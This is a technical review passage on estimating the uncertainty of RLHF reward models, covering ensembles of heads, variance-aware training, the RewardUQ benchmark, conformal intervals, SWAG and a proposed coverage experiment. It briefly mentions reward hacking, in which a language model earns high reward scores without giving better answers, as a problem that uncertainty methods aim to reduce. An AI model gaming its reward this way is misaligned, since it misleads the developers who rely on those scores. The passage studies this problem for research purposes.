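Measuring coverage requires a known true value and repeated datasets. Simulations of logistic regression have both, but their features are artificial. The simulation by Liu and colleagues, probably the closest to a reward model, has three features and tests a formula rather than the iterates. Experiments on language models have realistic features and real judgments, but usually only one dataset and no known reward, so they can't show whether a nominal 95% interval has 95% coverage. They can still measure how far retraining moves the scores and test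 whether an uncertainty estimate identifies unreliable predictions.

### Ten heads on one network

*Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) compared the scores of ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) used the same design and added larger reinforcement-learning experiments. The ten models have almost everything in common, though both papers call them independently trained.

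The researchers first train a single reward model built on Gemma-2B-it, a small Google language model, and stop early, when the loss reaches 0.3. They then attach nine more linear heads, freeze the rest of the network, and train all ten heads together for half a pass over the data. Each head has 2,048 weights.

The ten heads often disagreed. On four sets of test prompts, the variance of the ten scores for the same preferred response ranged from 3 to 14, with a median above 3.8 in every set, so the typical standard deviation was about 2. If the score gap between two responses rose from 0 to 2, the win probability would rise from 50% to 88%. Constant offsets between heads, which don't affect preferences, could explain some of the variance in single scores. They don't explain all the disagreement, because the gap between the preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially across heads.

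Because the ten heads train on the same data, their disagreement can only be algorithmic uncertainty, and it captures only part of that. One pass through the network produces all ten scores, and training minimises the sum of the ten losses, so the heads see the same comparisons in the same order and differ only in their weights at the start of this stage. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to limited data and random optimisation, but the heads share the same data and minibatches. Limited data matters only indirectly, by leaving directions in which the loss is flat and the initial differences persist.

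The training settings make this explanation plausible. The heads received 2,060 updates from a version of Adam, with a learning rate that fell from 10⁻⁵ towards zero. An Adam update typically moves a weight by no more than the learning rate, so the whole run could move each weight by only about 0.01. By default, PyTorch draws the starting weights of a layer this size from between −0.022 and 0.022. If the nine new heads started this way, much of their disagreement existed before training.

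In the one-feature models, two heads that see the same minibatches at γ = 0.1 lose 99.7% of their initial difference on the common feature over one pass, but only 6% on the rare one. If the heads' initial values have a standard deviation of 0.01, they will differ on the rare feature by about 0.009, although its standard error is 0.231. Their spread therefore depends on how the developer initialised them and provides almost no information about the data.

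### What variance-aware training gained

Both papers use the disagreement to make reinforcement learning more cautious. Standard RLHF penalises a language model for moving away from its original behaviour. The variance-aware version multiplies this penalty by the variance of the ten scores, so the model can change more where the heads agree. The table shows results for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, scored by a larger reward model. Each row compares many training runs with and without the variance weighting.

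| Experiment | Runs per method | Mean score, standard | Mean score, variance-aware | Variance, standard | Variance, variance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.060 | 0.012 |
| 2025 | 80 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.076 | 0.012 |

In 2024, the method made the results more consistent but lost most of the improvement over GPT-2's score of 0.19 before training. In 2025, with different prompts, the means were not significantly different. The share of runs that ended up scoring lower than the original model fell from 29% to 5%.

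Six further experiments in the 2025 paper replaced the ensemble with a language model that gave a range of plausible scores for each response. The share of poor runs fell in all six, and the paper reports every reduction as statistically significant. However, three of the reductions are small, one from 48% to 41% and two from 29% to 24%. An ordinary test of proportions for two groups of 80 runs gives p-values of about 0.2 for these three.

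The GPT-2 results suggest that a rough measure of disagreement can be useful, but they don't show that its magnitude is accurate. The penalty can help as long as the variance tends to be larger where the scores are less reliable, and the developer can adjust the penalty's overall strength.

### Four methods in one benchmark

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate the uncertainty of a reward. It trains reward models on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tests them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

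| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | Spread of 20 small networks on frozen features | 32 billion parameters |
| Ensemble of adapters | Spread of 8 LoRA adapters | 4 billion |
| Dropout | Spread of one model's scores under 20 random masks, each switching off some features | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | Posterior standard deviation from a formula | 32 billion |

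The main measure is a ranking score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses' scores don't overlap. The Bayesian head did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on the smallest dataset.

The choice of method mattered less than model size and especially the starting model. The two methods that use frozen features did much better when the network came from a reward model that its developers had already trained on about 26 million comparisons. With a general-purpose network, these two methods did worse than adapters and dropout, which also train the network.

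The benchmark also shows how much the spread of an ensemble depends on design choices. One term in the training loss pulls each head towards its own random starting point, to keep the heads different. Another pulls all scores towards zero. Without this second term, the heads could score at different overall levels and appear to disagree even if they all gave the same score differences between responses.

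### Why good calibration is not coverage

*RewardUQ* measures calibration in two ways. Expected calibration error groups test comparisons by predicted win probability and measures how closely each group's average prediction matches its share of wins. Expected bound calibration error uses the upper ends of the probability intervals instead, and counts an error only if a group's share of wins exceeds its average upper end. For the two model sizes the paper examines most closely, the first error was below 0.1 and the second below 0.01.

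A low bound error is easy to get, since an interval from 0% to 100% for every comparison has an error of zero. Narrow intervals can also have an error of zero while missing every true probability, because the measure averages over groups. In the earlier mixture of prompts, worked examples win 95% of the time for half the prompts and 55% for the other half. The interval for the win probability runs from 74.1% to 75.8%. It contains the overall win rate of 75%, so the bound error is zero, but it contains neither 95% nor 55%.

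The bound error can't confirm that the interval is valid for the overall rate either, because the benchmark never draws new training datasets. Each test label is a single choice by a person or an AI judge, so no test pair has a known win probability or true reward. The search for training settings also discarded any settings with a bound error above 0.01 on validation data, which favours low errors in the final results.

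The intervals don't have a stated confidence level either. The Bayesian head sets each interval at the score plus or minus half a posterior standard deviation. To save computation, it also omits the factor p(1 − p) from the curvature. This factor is at most 1/4, so omitting it at least halves the posterior standard deviation wherever the data outweigh the prior. Even if the posterior were otherwise correct, the interval for a single score would then contain the true score at most about 20% of the time. The interval for a score gap errs toward being too wide, because it pairs the highest plausible score for one response with the lowest for the other and ignores the correlation between their errors.

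### Intervals for ratings

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains on numerical ratings instead of comparisons. Its method, UARM, predicts a range of quantiles for each response's rating. It then uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of prediction intervals by counting how many held-out ratings they contain. If new responses come from the same population as the held-out ones, a 90% interval contains at least 90% of new ratings on average, even if the model is wrong.

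A conformal interval mostly reflects variation between individual ratings, whereas a standard error measures how well the data determine a parameter or an average reward. If people's ratings of a response are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a 90% interval for one new rating is about 3.3 points wide, however much training data there is. The standard error of the average of 10,000 such ratings is only 0.01.

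Pan and colleagues rank the test responses by each method's own uncertainty estimate and keep the more certain half. The table shows the share of variation in that half's ratings that the method's predictions explain. The experiments don't measure coverage.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
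| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best competing method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM did best on all three datasets, and the ensemble was only slightly better than choosing responses at random. However, each method chooses its own half, so its figure depends on both how accurate its predictions are and how easy its chosen responses are. According to the abstract, UARM also reduces reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores without giving better answers. But the reported experiments test only the reward models, and Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work.

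### SWAG and the spread of late iterates

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) is the best-known method that uses iterate spread in neural networks. It extends stochastic weight averaging, which averages the parameters over the later part of training, much like Polyak-Ruppert averaging with a constant step size. SWAG also measures how the iterates vary around this average and fits a normal distribution to them. A full covariance matrix would take too much memory, so SWAG approximates it by averaging a diagonal matrix of the parameters' variances and a low-rank matrix computed from the last few saved iterates. At test time, the developer draws several sets of parameters from the distribution and averages their predictions.

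SWAG is meant to approximate a Bayesian posterior. *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2023) describes the result as uncertainty about the parameters due to finite data, which is close to what a standard error measures. But SWAG uses the spread of the iterates without correcting for step size, minibatch size or the number of comparisons. Developers also usually save only one iterate per pass through the data. The saved iterates therefore don't record the correlation within a pass, and the long-run variance can't be recovered from them.

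*Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Onal, Flöge and colleagues, 2024) applied SWAG to LoRA adapters on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model and tested the method on multiple-choice questions. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood of the correct answer. Lower values are better, and confident mistakes raise the average sharply.

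| Dataset | One ordinary model | Ensemble of five | One SWAG run | Five SWAG runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| ARC Easy | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| ARC Challenge | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.91 |

A single SWAG run beat the ensemble on two datasets and lost on two, while five SWAG runs combined beat it on all four. On questions from datasets not used in training, a single SWAG run did worse than an ordinary model, and ensembles were best at detecting that the questions were unfamiliar. SWAG's weakness on unfamiliar questions matters for reward models because RLHF pushes the language model towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

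The gains don't show that the spread has the right size. Averaging the weights without adding any spread made the model more accurate but much more overconfident, with a loss of 1.00 on OpenBookQA. Drawing random parameters makes overconfident probabilities less extreme, so many different amounts of spread could have helped. Onal and colleagues point out that a developer can adjust the spread to trade accuracy against calibration, but a standard error can't be chosen this way.

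*RewardUQ*'s survey of reward-model methods doesn't include SWAG, and there seems to be no published reward model that uses it. SWAG would be straightforward to apply to a reward model, but it would not provide standard errors without a correction for the training settings.

### Errors that every ensemble member shares

Reward models trained on the same data can agree on an inaccurate score, because they share the data's sampling error and any bias that would remain with unlimited data. Developers nonetheless often take agreement between models as a sign that a score is reliable. Averaging K independent runs divides the algorithmic variance by K but leaves both shared errors unchanged.

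In the one-feature example, ten separate runs over the same 10,000 comparisons, each with ten passes and independently drawn minibatches, would give estimates with a standard deviation of about 0.0073. The average of these estimates would have a standard error of 0.0232, so a nominal 95% interval based on the standard deviation would contain the target only about 45% of the time. Some studies in *RewardUQ*'s survey train each ensemble member on a bootstrap sample of the comparisons, so that disagreement among members also reflects sampling error. Members that come from one pretrained network can still share a bias due to missing features, and resampling does not remove a bias in the labels, such as the errors of a single AI judge.

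*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) studies training a language model on the average of K reward models. It bounds how much true reward the language model can gain or lose from the difference between two reward functions. As K grows, the average approaches the expected reward over training runs, which the paper describes as "potentially biased". For independent runs, this gap shrinks like 1/√K, but the gap between the expected reward and the true reward stays the same. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from experiments, finding that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

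### An experiment that would measure coverage

For a particular reward model, a laboratory could test single-run standard errors directly by generating the preferences itself. With a linear head, the experiment would go as follows:

1. **Choose the truth.** Take a large pool of real prompts with pairs of responses, and use an existing reward model's scores as the true rewards. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a known win probability for every pair.
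2. **Find the target.** Fit the head to the whole pool using the win probabilities themselves instead of random labels. This gives θ* exactly, even if a linear head can't reproduce the true rewards.
3. **Choose the quantities.** List several hundred score gaps in advance, including some that depend on rare features.
4. **Repeat the data collection.** Draw 10,000 pairs from the pool with replacement, draw a random winner for each, train once, and record every estimated gap and its single-run standard error. Do this 1,000 times.
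5. **Compare.** For each gap, divide the average single-run standard error by the standard deviation of the 1,000 estimates, and count how often the interval contains the target.

Each repetition needs new pairs as well as new winners, because the choice of pairs also affects the estimate if the head can't reproduce the true rewards. With 1,000 repetitions, the measured coverage would typically be within 0.7 percentage points of the actual coverage. Training twice on each dataset with different seeds would also separate the variance due to the seed (the algorithmic variance) from the variance due to the data, since the algorithmic variance is half the average squared difference between the paired estimates.

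The laboratory needs to compute the features only once, so 1,000 runs of 20 passes with 4,096 features take a few trillion operations, or minutes on a graphics processor. The laboratory could then give each simulated annotator a random preference for long answers and check whether minibatches of whole clusters restore the coverage.

The same experiment takes a lot of computation when every layer is trainable. Banerjee and colleagues needed 51 hours on four graphics processors to train their initial 2-billion-parameter reward model. At that speed, 200 repetitions would take 14 months on the same hardware, but 20 would take six weeks. Twenty estimates determine a standard deviation to within about 16%, which is enough to detect a single-run standard error that is too small by a factor of two.

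The large network's weights have no unique target, so this version should test only the intervals for score gaps. It should compare each interval with the average estimate across datasets, to check the interval's width, and with the true gap, which the experimenters know because they chose the rewards. If the intervals usually contain the average estimate but miss the true gap, the single-run method has measured the variation correctly and the reward model is biased.
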